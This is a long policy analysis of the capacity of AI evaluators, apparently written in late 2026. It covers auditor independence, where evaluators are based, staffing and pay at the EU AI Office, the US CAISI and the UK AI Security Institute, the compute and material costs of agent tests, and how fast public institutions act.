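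Limits on how much an auditor can earn from one client are harder to meet in such a concentrated industry. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues name seven companies in their comparison of developers' safety policies: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. A firm that audited only these companies could stay under a 15% limit only if all seven hired it and paid nearly equal fees. Under a 10% limit, it would need at least ten clients. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could earn money from other work. The second option favours large professional firms over small specialist ones, which have the most experience of testing frontier models.

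Evaluators can also rely on donations instead of client fees. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, so a limit on client fees would hardly affect it. But it uses large amounts of free model access from the developers and needs their cooperation for future assessments. Refusing donations from the developers' employees also excludes some of the donors who know the field best.

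### Where the evaluators are

Evaluators are concentrated in a few rich countries. In December 2025 eight organisations, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on shared standards. All eight are in the United States or the United Kingdom. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found that the founding leaders of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors all came from those two countries, the European Union and Canada. They also found no fully published independent audit of a deployed AI system in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

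Money and hardware explain only part of the shortage of evaluators. Adan and colleagues describe a study of fetal ultrasound in which hospitals in five African countries supplied scans and a team in Barcelona designed and ran the evaluation. The study needed only one consumer-grade graphics processor, but the African hospitals lacked expertise, institutional support and authority over the work. National wealth doesn't fully explain the shortage either. Neither Canada nor Kenya has a documented record of running a model in the international network's joint testing exercises, although Canada wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi. Adan and colleagues can't tell from the documents whether Canada chose that role.

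The clustering affects what evaluators can notice. In a 2025 exercise, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part, and Kenya did not control the scoring tools. The records don't prove that this caused the errors, but speakers of those languages were the most likely to catch them. Native speakers with the technical training to question a scoring system are also scarce, and a worldwide count of machine-learning engineers doesn't show how many there are.

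China has the largest gap among countries that build frontier models. Brundage and colleagues know of no outside testing of Chinese systems before release, though Shanghai AI Lab's risk framework mentions third-party audits. Foreign evaluators can't easily fill the gap, because Chinese law requires companies to store personal information and "important data" in the country, and to pass a security assessment and get government approval before sending it abroad. American investment reviews and export controls can likewise keep countries the US government distrusts from accessing American AI data and technology. Outsiders can test Chinese open-weight models, but an audit of the companies would probably need evaluators inside China.

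## Why do governments find it hard to hire and keep evaluators?

Governments compete with developers and non-profits for the same few hundred people, but three public bodies have had very different results. The UK's AI Security Institute employs more than 100 technical staff, even though it can't compel developers to do anything. The EU AI Office has legal power over developers, but its unit for the most dangerous models has only about 40 people. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is in the country with the most frontier developers, but it has roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget and no permanent director. These differences suggest that the scarce labour market is only part of the explanation.

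### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office opened in 2024 and has well over 100 responsibilities, so its total headcount is a poor guide to how many people can test a model. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). A few weeks later Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit had 36 people.

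Both figures could be right. A few departures between June and late July would explain the difference, as would counting different groups, such as trainees or officials on loan from national governments. Around 1 August, Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance had 71 people combined, which fits either number. The difference between 36 and 40 matters little for judging capacity. Based on the expert estimates in the previous section, 40 people who did nothing else could thoroughly test between one and ten models a year, and the safety unit has a lot of other work.

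The office has also grown more slowly than it planned. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written in autumn 2025, reported more than 125 staff and a plan to recruit another 35 by the end of that year. By the following June the office had added perhaps 15, although the staff totals for both dates are minimums and some new recruits may have replaced people who left. Senior posts were slow to fill too. Applications for a lead scientific adviser, who would evaluate general-purpose models, closed in December 2024, but the post was still vacant in autumn 2025, as was the post of safety unit head. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, had become chief scientific adviser by August 2026.

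In the summer of 2026 the Commission advertised new contract posts in the safety and compliance units. Politis reported that the Commission expected about 40 positions to open across the two units during 2027, which would bring them to around 110 people if nobody left. Pour Demain, a think tank, wants at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites this recommendation in calling the office significantly under-resourced. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, asked in December 2024 for at least 200 people in the two units. Neither target is based on a count of models and the hours needed to supervise them, but both are far above the 71 people the units had when the office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026.

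Meanwhile, amendments to the AI Act have expanded the office's duties, putting it in charge of AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model and of AI systems inside very large online platforms. The office can appoint members of a 60-member scientific panel to carry out evaluations, which brings in expertise without permanent posts. But Christoph warns that the pool of outsiders qualified to assess frontier models is even smaller than the office's own team.

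### CAISSI

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISSI in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* had estimated that the British budget was almost six times as large as the American one. The Associated Press figure fits the published budgets better, since the British institute's budget is £66 million a year, or about $88 million.

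The number of staff at CAISSI is harder to establish. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes six small teams, covering subjects such as cyber, chemical and biological risks and the security of AI agents, but gives no headcount. Transformer reported that the British institute had more than three times CAISSI's staff. CAISSI therefore has fewer than about 85 people if that compares everyone at both bodies, or fewer than about 35 if it counts only the British technical staff. The budget suggests a number in the lower half of that range. A budget of $10 million would pay 51 people at $195,200 each, the top salary in a December 2025 job advert, and leave almost nothing for pensions, offices or computing.

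Politicians from both parties want to spend more but haven't settled on an amount. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Obernolte thought that too little and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needs. A second withdrawn amendment would have removed the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Babin, suggested that funding should perhaps be even higher than the amendments proposed.

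Obernolte also has a broader draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported that it would give the centre $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029. The draft would allow higher pay for critical technical experts, but ArcaMax reported that the centre's authorities would end three years after enactment, which might reasonably make an engineer hesitate to choose a job there over one at a developer. OpenAI, which CAISSI tests, has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money. The allocation had not changed by November 2026, when the Associated Press still put it at $10 million a year.

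### The UK's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute started in 2023 and grew quickly. By August 2025 it employed about 250 people, about 90 of them technical, and by June 2026 its *About* page listed more than 100 technical staff. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article published in The Star, gave it "roughly 100 employees" in May, but that number probably leaves out the policy and operations teams.

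The AI Security Institute's founders wanted it to work outside normal civil service procedure. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs it, told Transformer that this freedom let it act like "great startups within government". The job in the institute's *Expression of Interest* advert is exempt from the pay framework that normally covers the civil service's digital staff. Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, made up of a base salary and a technical allowance. The highest base salary is £74,605, and an allowance of £70,395 brings the top level to £145,000.

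The institute also adapts its hiring process to the job and the candidate, according to its careers page. Candidates for technical jobs submit a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills assessments, and have two to four interviews, one of them with the leadership. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor their visas, but non-technical staff must meet the usual civil service rules. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco, leads its red team, which attacks models' safeguards.

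The table compares the three bodies. The European funding figure, which Transformer cites from the Center for Future Generations, has no stated time period, so it can't be compared directly with the other two.

| | EU AI Office | CAISSI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | Over 140 (June 2026) | Less than a third of UK AISI's (July 2026) | About 250 (August 2025) |
| Specialist staff | 36 to just over 40 in the safety unit (June–July 2026) | Six small teams (September 2026) | Over 100 technical staff (June 2026) |
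| Funding | €46.5 million (autumn 2025) | Up to $10 million (fiscal 2026) | £66 million a year (June 2026) |
| Advertised pay | $55,000–120,000 (autumn 2025) | $120,579–195,200 (December 2025) | £65,000–145,000, about $87,000–195,000 (2026) |
| Nationality | EU citizens (autumn 2025) | US citizens (September 2026) | Almost any for technical jobs (November 2026) |
| Technical recruitment | About 40 posts expected in two units during 2027 | No team hiring (30 September 2026) | No open technical jobs (late November 2026) |
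| Leadership | Chief scientific adviser in post (August 2026) | Acting director since July 2026 | New directors by 30 November 2026 |

### Pay, and money for posts

All three bodies pay far less than the leading developers. Transformer reported that technical staff at top AI companies can easily earn seven-figure packages, and that a few have received hundreds of millions of dollars. Even a $1 million package is about five times the top salary at UK AISI or in CAISSI's advert, and more than eight times the top of the European range. Some benefits narrow the gap slightly. EU officials pay very little tax on their salaries, and UK AISI contributes 28.97% of base salary to each employee's pension, or about £21,600 a year at the top level. Developers also usually pay partly in shares, whose value can fall.

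Joining a government institute can also mean giving up shares in AI companies. Hogarth was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 The Star reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. Giving up a gain that large costs more than any difference in salary. Several of the institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages and described their time there as a "tour of duty".

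Government pay looks much more competitive in the wider market for engineers. CAISSI's advertised salary range includes both averages that Stein and colleagues found for American deep-learning engineers. A government paying these salaries can therefore afford competent engineers, but it struggles to afford those who have worked on frontier models, who are the people who know how the models fail. Non-profits such as METR can also outbid it.

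Pay can't explain why London has so many more evaluators than Washington, because the two bodies' top salaries are almost identical. The comparison is imperfect, since developers in San Francisco may pay more than their London offices do, and an American evaluator may therefore give up more by choosing public service. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in July that government struggles to recruit testing experts, and cited private-sector pay, FedScoop reported. But CAISI couldn't afford 100 technical staff even if 100 qualified people applied on its present terms. Higher salaries would attract more candidates, but without a bigger budget they would leave CAISI with fewer staff.

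The vacancies also suggest that capped pay is not the main obstacle. If it were, all three bodies should have posts they couldn't fill. But on 30 September 2026, CAISSI's careers page listed all six of its teams as not hiring. The British institute still advertised a few technical jobs in October, including one for a senior software engineer on chemical and biological risks, but had none by late November. At that point, even if many good applicants had suddenly appeared, neither body could have used them to run more tests without first creating posts for them. A lack of adverts can have other causes, such as a pause for reorganisation, and CAISSI had no permanent director to decide whom it needed. The AI Office, by contrast, has posts and has been slow to fill them.

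### Speed and eligibility

The best evidence that slow hiring loses candidates comes from the EU's AI Office, where recruitment takes several months. Risto Uuk, who leads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that some candidates took other jobs while they waited. Uuk is only one source, and the institute campaigns for stronger oversight and donates to Transformer's publisher. The account is still plausible, because the candidates the office most wants tend to have the most offers and so the least reason to wait.

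American hiring procedures add other hurdles. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* describes an AI research scientist post that was open from 4 to 29 December 2025. Applicants had to apply through the federal jobs website and list the hours they worked in each earlier job. Reviewers would read only the first two pages of a résumé. Anyone who had filled in CAISI's own expression-of-interest form still had to apply separately. These rules don't show how long a hiring decision takes, and the British institute's tests and interviews may not be quick either. Without time-to-hire figures for each body, we can only guess how much speed matters outside Brussels.

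Eligibility rules exclude some candidates outright. Staff at the European Commission's AI Office must be EU citizens, and the Commission also faces pressure to balance the 27 nationalities among its staff. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubts that any written rule requires this balance and attributes it to an implicit political wish. A manager hiring a specialist in cyber evaluations may still feel that pressure. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, said that even if the office had more posts to offer, it would find few qualified Europeans. Many have moved to the United States for better pay or prefer European AI hubs such as London and Paris to Brussels.

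CAISSI's citizenship rule does less obvious damage because the United States has far more frontier AI staff to draw on, but it applies to every job at the centre. The centre also generally expects all staff to work in person in Washington or San Francisco. Britain lets security requirements vary with the job. Most clearances below the highest level usually require at least two years' recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. A newly arrived foreign researcher could therefore test a model's general abilities at once but might have to wait years to work on the most secret material.

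Nationality rules may also help to explain why the AI Office trails the British institute in recruitment, even though it has a law to enforce, unlike the institute, and one might expect legal power to attract ambitious recruits. Uuk suggested a different reason: many of the institute's staff can concentrate on advanced models without having to regulate anyone. The institute also advertises freedom to pursue research ideas and chances to publish. A job in Brussels is more likely to involve documents, deadlines and legal challenges, and some researchers would turn that down at any salary.

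### Political instability

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI. Burns had the experience that the centre finds hardest to hire. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that the administration pushed Burns out after four days because of ties to Anthropic. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) quoted an official who thanked Burns and said only that the department wanted to move in another direction.

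Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. Johnson reported in July that Fall had left after three months (*Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*). The Commerce Department gave no reason, though Axios's sources said that Fall had resigned. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has since also been the centre's acting director. By November, the centre had lost more staff and stopped publishing its research, and officials had asked it to report informally to a White House office. Some observers told the Associated Press that this reporting arrangement could politicise the centre's findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more money.

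Staff already had reason to feel insecure. In February 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, including staff at CAISI's predecessor. The cuts targeted workers still on probation, and a new body is especially exposed because so many of its staff are recent hires. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warned in Axios (2025) that losing so many technical employees would gravely undermine American leadership in AI. Even the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's AI programme, has since asked Congress to protect the centre's mission from political turnover.

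No public data show how many candidates this has put off, but the Burns episode adds a risk for anyone at a developer who is considering the move. They would give up most of their pay and perhaps their shares, and an official might then reject them because of the company they had worked for. A larger salary does little to reduce that risk.

The British institute's leadership has also changed. Adam Beaumont was interim director in June 2026, but by the end of November the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, both named on the institute's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Jade Leung stepped back as chief technology officer at the end of September because of personal circumstances but stayed at the institute as vice-chair. By late November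 the institute's careers page described Geoffrey Irving as the former chief scientist, and an October job listing invited expressions of interest in the post of research director.

So much senior turnover in six months may yet damage the institute's work, but it has kept its purpose under three prime ministers from two parties: Rishi Sunak, who founded it, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham. A recruit in London can expect the job to survive an election. A recruit in Washington has much less assurance of that, because the American centre has had a new name, a new emphasis and a series of leaders since the change of president in 2025.

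### Where people go when they leave

Public evidence on evaluators leaving government for industry consists mostly of individual cases. The Associated Press mentioned departures from CAISI without saying how many people left or where they went. Uuk described candidates who never started. At least two AI Office employees left in 2025, according to their LinkedIn profiles, but both moved to the British institute, which is also a public employer but offers better-funded work and higher pay.

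Some people will accept a large pay cut to do this work for a government. Leung came to the British institute from OpenAI and Irving from Google DeepMind, and Simon Möller left Google for the AI Office's safety unit. Journalists are more likely to report a famous researcher joining a government than an ordinary engineer leaving one, so these well-known moves don't establish whether more people enter government than leave it.

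How long technical staff stay matters as much as whether they join. A tour of duty is meant to be temporary. If the average technical employee stayed for two years, a team of 100 would have to hire 50 people a year to stay the same size, and it would lose people soon after they became good at the job. If they stayed for four years, it would have to hire 25. These lengths are only illustrative, but they show why headcount alone can make an institute that depends on short stays look more capable than it is, and why a long hiring pause would soon shrink it.

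### What the British case shows

The British institute recruited more than 100 technical staff in under three years, from the same international labour market as the other two bodies and for a small fraction of what developers pay. The much smaller teams in Brussels and Washington are therefore largely a result of policy. Britain gave its institute money, an exemption from normal pay scales and the freedom to hire foreigners, and three successive prime ministers kept it going. These four causes occurred together, and three cases are too few to show how much each contributed. Pay alone doesn't explain the difference between Britain and the United States, because their salary ceilings are nearly equal. Legal powers aren't enough to attract staff either, since the AI Office has them and has a much smaller team than the British institute, which has none.

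Britain also had advantages that another government couldn't copy just by changing its rules. London already had a large AI industry, centred on Google DeepMind, and the institute began early, when few other governments were looking for the same people. It also offers recruits plenty of computing power and pre-release access to several frontier models, which researchers can hardly find anywhere else outside the developers. Britain's success in building capacity is partly a result of this access, and a body without it would have a harder time attracting the same people even with the same budget.

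The case is also limited in scale, as no government has yet hired the hundreds of public auditors that Stein and colleagues had in mind. The British technical team grew from about 90 to just over 100 between August 2025 and June 2026, much more slowly than in its first two years. The institute may have reached the size its budget allows, or it may be running out of people willing to work for £145,000 or less. It had no technical vacancies in November, which favours the first explanation, but only a renewed attempt to grow would settle the question.

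Governments can also fill their posts by taking staff from one another. Friederike Grosse-Holz left the British institute for the AI Office, and two of the AI Office's staff moved to the institute. If the Commission filled its 40 new positions mainly with evaluators from London, it would have enough people to use its legal powers more fully, but Europe would have no more evaluators than before.

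## What do the tests cost in compute and materials?

An institute that has hired evaluators must also pay for the computing they use. This cost was fairly small when a model only had to answer a list of questions once. Stanford researchers released HELM, a large collection of such tests, in 2022. Testing one commercial model on it cost between $85 and $10,926 in fees, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Other researchers later cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order.

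Tests of agents are harder to shrink. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Choosing a smaller set of agent tasks has cut costs by a factor of only 2 to 3.5, because a single task can be long and expensive.

### Longer runs, more repeats, more set-ups

Developers charge by the token, a chunk of text usually a little shorter than a word. Agents use many tokens because the model rereads the record of its earlier steps before each new one. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions on an hour's task, and billions on a week's work. The trend is based on 289 software and cyber tasks, which vary a lot around it, and it may not hold in other fields.

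The number of tokens a model is allowed to use can determine its test result. In The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. When AISI raised the limit on its narrower cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the best models went from completing roughly 2-hour tasks 80% of the time to completing 14-hour tasks at the same rate. Extra tokens didn't help on HealthBench, a medical test. The expense therefore falls mainly in fields such as hacking and programming, where an agent can check its own work and try again.

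Evaluators also have to repeat each task, since an agent may solve it once and fail the next time. If an agent's true success rate is one half, the standard error of the rate measured over R runs is √(0.25/R). Six runs give an error of about 20 percentage points, and 24 runs give about 10. Averaging over many tasks reduces the error for the whole suite, but not for a single important task, such as a complete network attack. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six runs per task, or about 1,000 runs per model. AISI averaged 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens each for three of the models it tested on The Last Ones.

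Before the main runs, METR tries the model on a separate, small set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. The choice of scaffold affects cost as well as performance. In one comparison that Hugging Face cites, the most expensive agent configuration cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks.

### The cost formula

These factors combine in a simple formula:

cost = tasks × repeats × tokens per run × price per token + tools + people.

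The price depends on the kind of token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million tokens for text the model reads, $40 for text it writes, and $0.20 for cached text, which the model has already read and the server has kept. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, except that cached text costs $0.40.

The table applies Fable 5.2's prices to two invented tests. In the agent test, 96% of the tokens are cached text, 3% are new text that the model reads and 1% are text that it writes. One run costs $41.60, made up of $9.60 for cached text, $12 for new text and $20 for written text, ignoring any charge for storing text in the cache. Staff earn $195,200 a year, the top of CAISSI's advertised range. The virtual computers are billed for five hours per main run at OpenAI's rate for a 16-gigabyte machine.

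| | Question-and-answer test | Long agent test |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 50 |
| Repeats | 4 | 10 |
| Tokens per run | 500 read, 1,000 written | 50 million |
| Model fees per run | 4.4 cents | $41.60 |
| Model fees, all runs | $88 | $20,800 |
| Five set-ups on ten practice tasks, three times each | None | $6,240 |
| Virtual computers | None | $3,600 |
| Staff | $3,750 (one person, one week) | $22,500 (three people, two weeks) |
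| Total | About $3,800 | About $53,100 |

The agent test costs more than 200 times as much in model fees for the main runs, but staff pay is still a large part of its total cost. Neither test's total includes the cost of writing the tasks. Week-long tasks may need a billion tokens per run. At that length, the main runs alone would cost $416,000, and compute would cost far more than staff.

The price per run is realistic for a long attempt. Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* cites an AISI paper in which the best 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $80, almost the same rate per token. Many runs are cheaper. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, presumably because many ended early.

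Most of the uncertainty comes from caching. If the evaluator paid full price for every token read, the same run would cost $416 and the main runs $208,000. Caching can also cause published figures to be wrong. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) describes a 50-task run with a published cost of $489.29, which the researchers reconstructed as $41.76 from the tokens used.

### Published costs of agent tests

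The best public cost figures come from academic benchmarks. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues spent about $40,000 testing nine models on nine benchmarks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) put the median cost of running one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800. *EarlyEval* (2026) found that one run of a software-repair test involving images cost over $2,200 with the most expensive model. The table adds figures from Hugging Face.

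| Test | What one evaluation covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One agent repairs software in 50 cases | $4–1,600 |
| GAIA | One agent answers questions that require tools | $7.80–2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | One agent enters 75 machine-learning contests | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent reproduces 20 research papers | About $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine benchmarks | About $40,000 |

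Almost all of these figures are for a single attempt at each task. Repeating the last row's tests eight times would cost about $320,000. Repeats can change the results considerably. On a customer-service benchmark, one agent's score fell from 60% to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight attempts. The runs were also short. Kapoor and colleagues recorded 21,730 runs that used 2.5 billion tokens in total, or about 115,000 each, whereas the invented agent test uses 50 million.

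Spending more on a test doesn't guarantee a better measurement. On the GAIA benchmark, one agent cost $2,828 to run and got 28.5% right, while another cost $1,686 and got 57.6% right. An evaluator who had tested only the first agent would have spent more and underestimated what agents could do.

Hugging Face argues that academics, journalists and government institutes now run out of money before they run out of technical ability. That is plausible for a university group, because one PaperBench evaluation is a serious expense for it. It is much less convincing for the British institute, which has £66 million a year, unless its tests become far longer.

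### People to compare with, and flaws to find

A token count measures how much work an agent did, not how hard the task was. To measure difficulty, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on the tasks they gave to models. Longer tasks cost more to time. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, according to Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. In April 2026 the longest tasks in METR's suite took people about 30 hours, which would cost $1,500 at the same rate. Three attempts at each of twenty 160-hour tasks would cost $480,000, because METR would pay for failed attempts too. METR could use the results for many models, but it would first have to find good programmers who could leave their jobs for a month.

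Estimating how long people take on a task is cheaper than measuring it. Newsroom America described the long tasks in METR's November update by how long people would probably take. Some older tasks also lack a measured time because nobody who tried them succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the estimated speed of progress by less than 10%, but counting failed human attempts raised the estimates for individual models by 28 to 47%. Cheap human comparisons may therefore be good enough for tracking the trend, but they are a weaker basis for deciding whether one model has crossed a danger threshold.

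Some security tests need expensive materials. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that larger tests were becoming too expensive for some evaluators. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, had been asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, based on serious unpublished software flaws. Canal said one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that the company would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before any model ran. A flaw also becomes much less useful as a test once it is public, because later models may have been trained on descriptions of it.

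Canal's figures are one bidder's account of a secretive market. Not every cyber test needs such purchases. Anthropic reports results on a test of whether models can rediscover flaws, which requires no purchase if the flaws are already on record, but a high score may then partly reflect memory of those flaws.

### Who pays

Private evaluators rely heavily on free tokens from the developers they assess. Even METR, which otherwise runs on donations, uses them. AVERI, Miles Brundage's auditing institute, refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts credits from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Brundage has suggested that the industry pool funds to pay for audits on a larger scale.

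Credits cost a developer less than their list price, because it pays only to run the model. They can cover the largest expense in a long agent test, but not staff, human comparisons or unpublished flaws. An evaluator may also be unable to use all its credits in time, because developers limit how fast it can send requests. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that expensive tests, short deadlines and limited access all result from the arrangement being voluntary. That is a fair description of token costs, because the developer sets the price and can waive it, but human comparisons would cost the same if the law required access.

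Other evaluators sell their work. Epoch AI, a research organisation, lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU AI Office among its clients. OpenAI's commissions included work on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark used to test developers' models, including OpenAI's own.

### Public and secure computing

Public supercomputers help with only some of this work. Britain's AI Research Resource, the American National AI Research Resource and the EU's EuroHPC machines can run open-weight models, and white-box tests need that sort of hardware. But an evaluator can't run Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra on them without the weights, so testing closed models depends on whether a public body has credits or cash.

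The three governments use their money differently. The British institute runs very long tests itself. The EU AI Office has bought technical consultations from Epoch AI. In the United States, the America First Policy Institute says CAISI has fewer staff for its budget than most agencies because of its computing costs. NIST is also building shared test materials. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the platform will provide exclusive data for grading models.

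Half of CAISSI's $10 million would cover the model fees and set-up trials for about 185 tests like the one in the table, more than its small staff could run. If each run used a billion tokens, the same money would cover only nine tests. Compute is therefore unlikely to limit how many ordinary agent tests CAISSI can run, but it could soon limit the number of week-long ones.

A test of whether a model can help with nuclear or biological weapons may need secret questions and answers, which evaluators can't send to an ordinary commercial server. They need computers in buildings the government has approved for secret work, and staff with security clearances. The America First Policy Institute reports that US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, acquired 28 Nvidia H100 chips for classified work in 2025. The command's chief data officer knew of nobody else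 in the Defense Department with as much computing power on classified networks. Renting 28 H100s commercially for a year would cost about $613,000, at the hourly rate of $2.50 per chip that Hugging Face uses. Approved facilities seem much scarcer than money for chips, although this example concerns military users, not evaluators.

Security for unclassified government work is much cheaper. OpenAI charges 10% more for servers that meet FedRAMP, the federal standard for cloud services.

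Some biological questions also require laboratory experiments. A written test can show whether a model gives accurate advice, but not whether a beginner who follows it would do better in the lab. Testing this safely requires harmless stand-ins for dangerous organisms, trained supervisors and controlled rooms, and cheaper tokens won't reduce those costs.

### Do falling prices offset longer tests?

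Some recent models are cheaper than the versions they replaced. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less than Fable 5.1 for text that the model reads and writes. GPT-6.2 Astra is also 20% cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, and its cached text is 60% cheaper. The 50-million-token run in the table would have cost $88 with GPT-6 Astra and costs about $51 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Over a longer period, the price of testing a leading model has barely changed. At the prices that *TraceBench* (2026) used in August, the same run would have cost $44 with Opus 4.6 and $46.50 with GPT-5.5. Fable 5.2 now costs slightly less than either, and GPT-6.2 Astra slightly more. Developers also sell cheaper models, but an evaluator who needs to know what the newest model can do has to pay that model's price.

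The tasks are also getting longer. AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or about sixfold a year. If the relationship AISI found for token use holds, the hardest tasks models can complete would need 3.5 to 6 times as many tokens each year. The price per token would have to fall by about 70 to 85% a year to keep the cost of a run constant.

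More efficient models could weaken that relationship. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and retries, and AISI has found that newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens. But cheap tokens let people who want to misuse a model run it for longer. An evaluator who kept the old token limit as prices fell would be testing for an attacker with less and less money. AISI is developing ways to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

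## Can public institutions act as fast as the models change?

An overseer with enough staff and computing power can still finish its work too late. Stan noted that OpenAI's flagship model in late July 2026 was Sol. By late November, OpenAI had replaced it with GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6.2 Astra, a pace of about one new flagship every two months. A point release such as 6.2 may change little, but outsiders can't know that until they test it.

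The table compares that pace with some recent government timetables.

| What happened | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI replaced its flagship twice | Late July 2026 | Late November 2026 | About 4 months |
| AI Office gained enforcement powers after the AI Act became law | August 2024 | August 2026 | 24 months |
| AI Office used those powers to request information | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 1 month |
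| EU passed an amendment to delay the Act's high-risk rules | November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 months |
| US agencies got their own version of ChatGPT after its public launch | November 2022 | January 2025 | 26 months |
| Commission opened cases over missing deforestation authorities | December 2023 (deadline) | November 2026 | Almost 35 months |

The quickest government step was the AI Office's letters to more than 30 companies, which *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) described as the office's first enforcement action. The office can send a letter without a new standard or a finding of fault, but penalties take much longer. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, whose duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened a case against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the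 first year.

Governments also buy technology slowly. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) attributes this to convoluted purchasing rules, old computer systems, security needs and officials who gain little by trying something new. Vaintrob suggests that one agency's approval of a product should count at other agencies. The ChatGPT row is only a rough measure of this delay, because agencies could use other AI products before OpenAI announced a government version.

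A constant delay does more harm as models improve faster. Suppose an overseer's tests are always a year out of date, while the length of cyber tasks that models can complete keeps growing about sixfold a year, as AISI estimated. When models can complete 12-hour tasks, the overseer's tests stop at 2 hours. A year later, models can complete 72-hour tasks and the tests stop at 12. The overseer is still one year behind, but the untested range has grown from 10 hours to 60. The trend may not last, and it comes only from cyber tasks.

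### Why the EU delayed its high-risk rules

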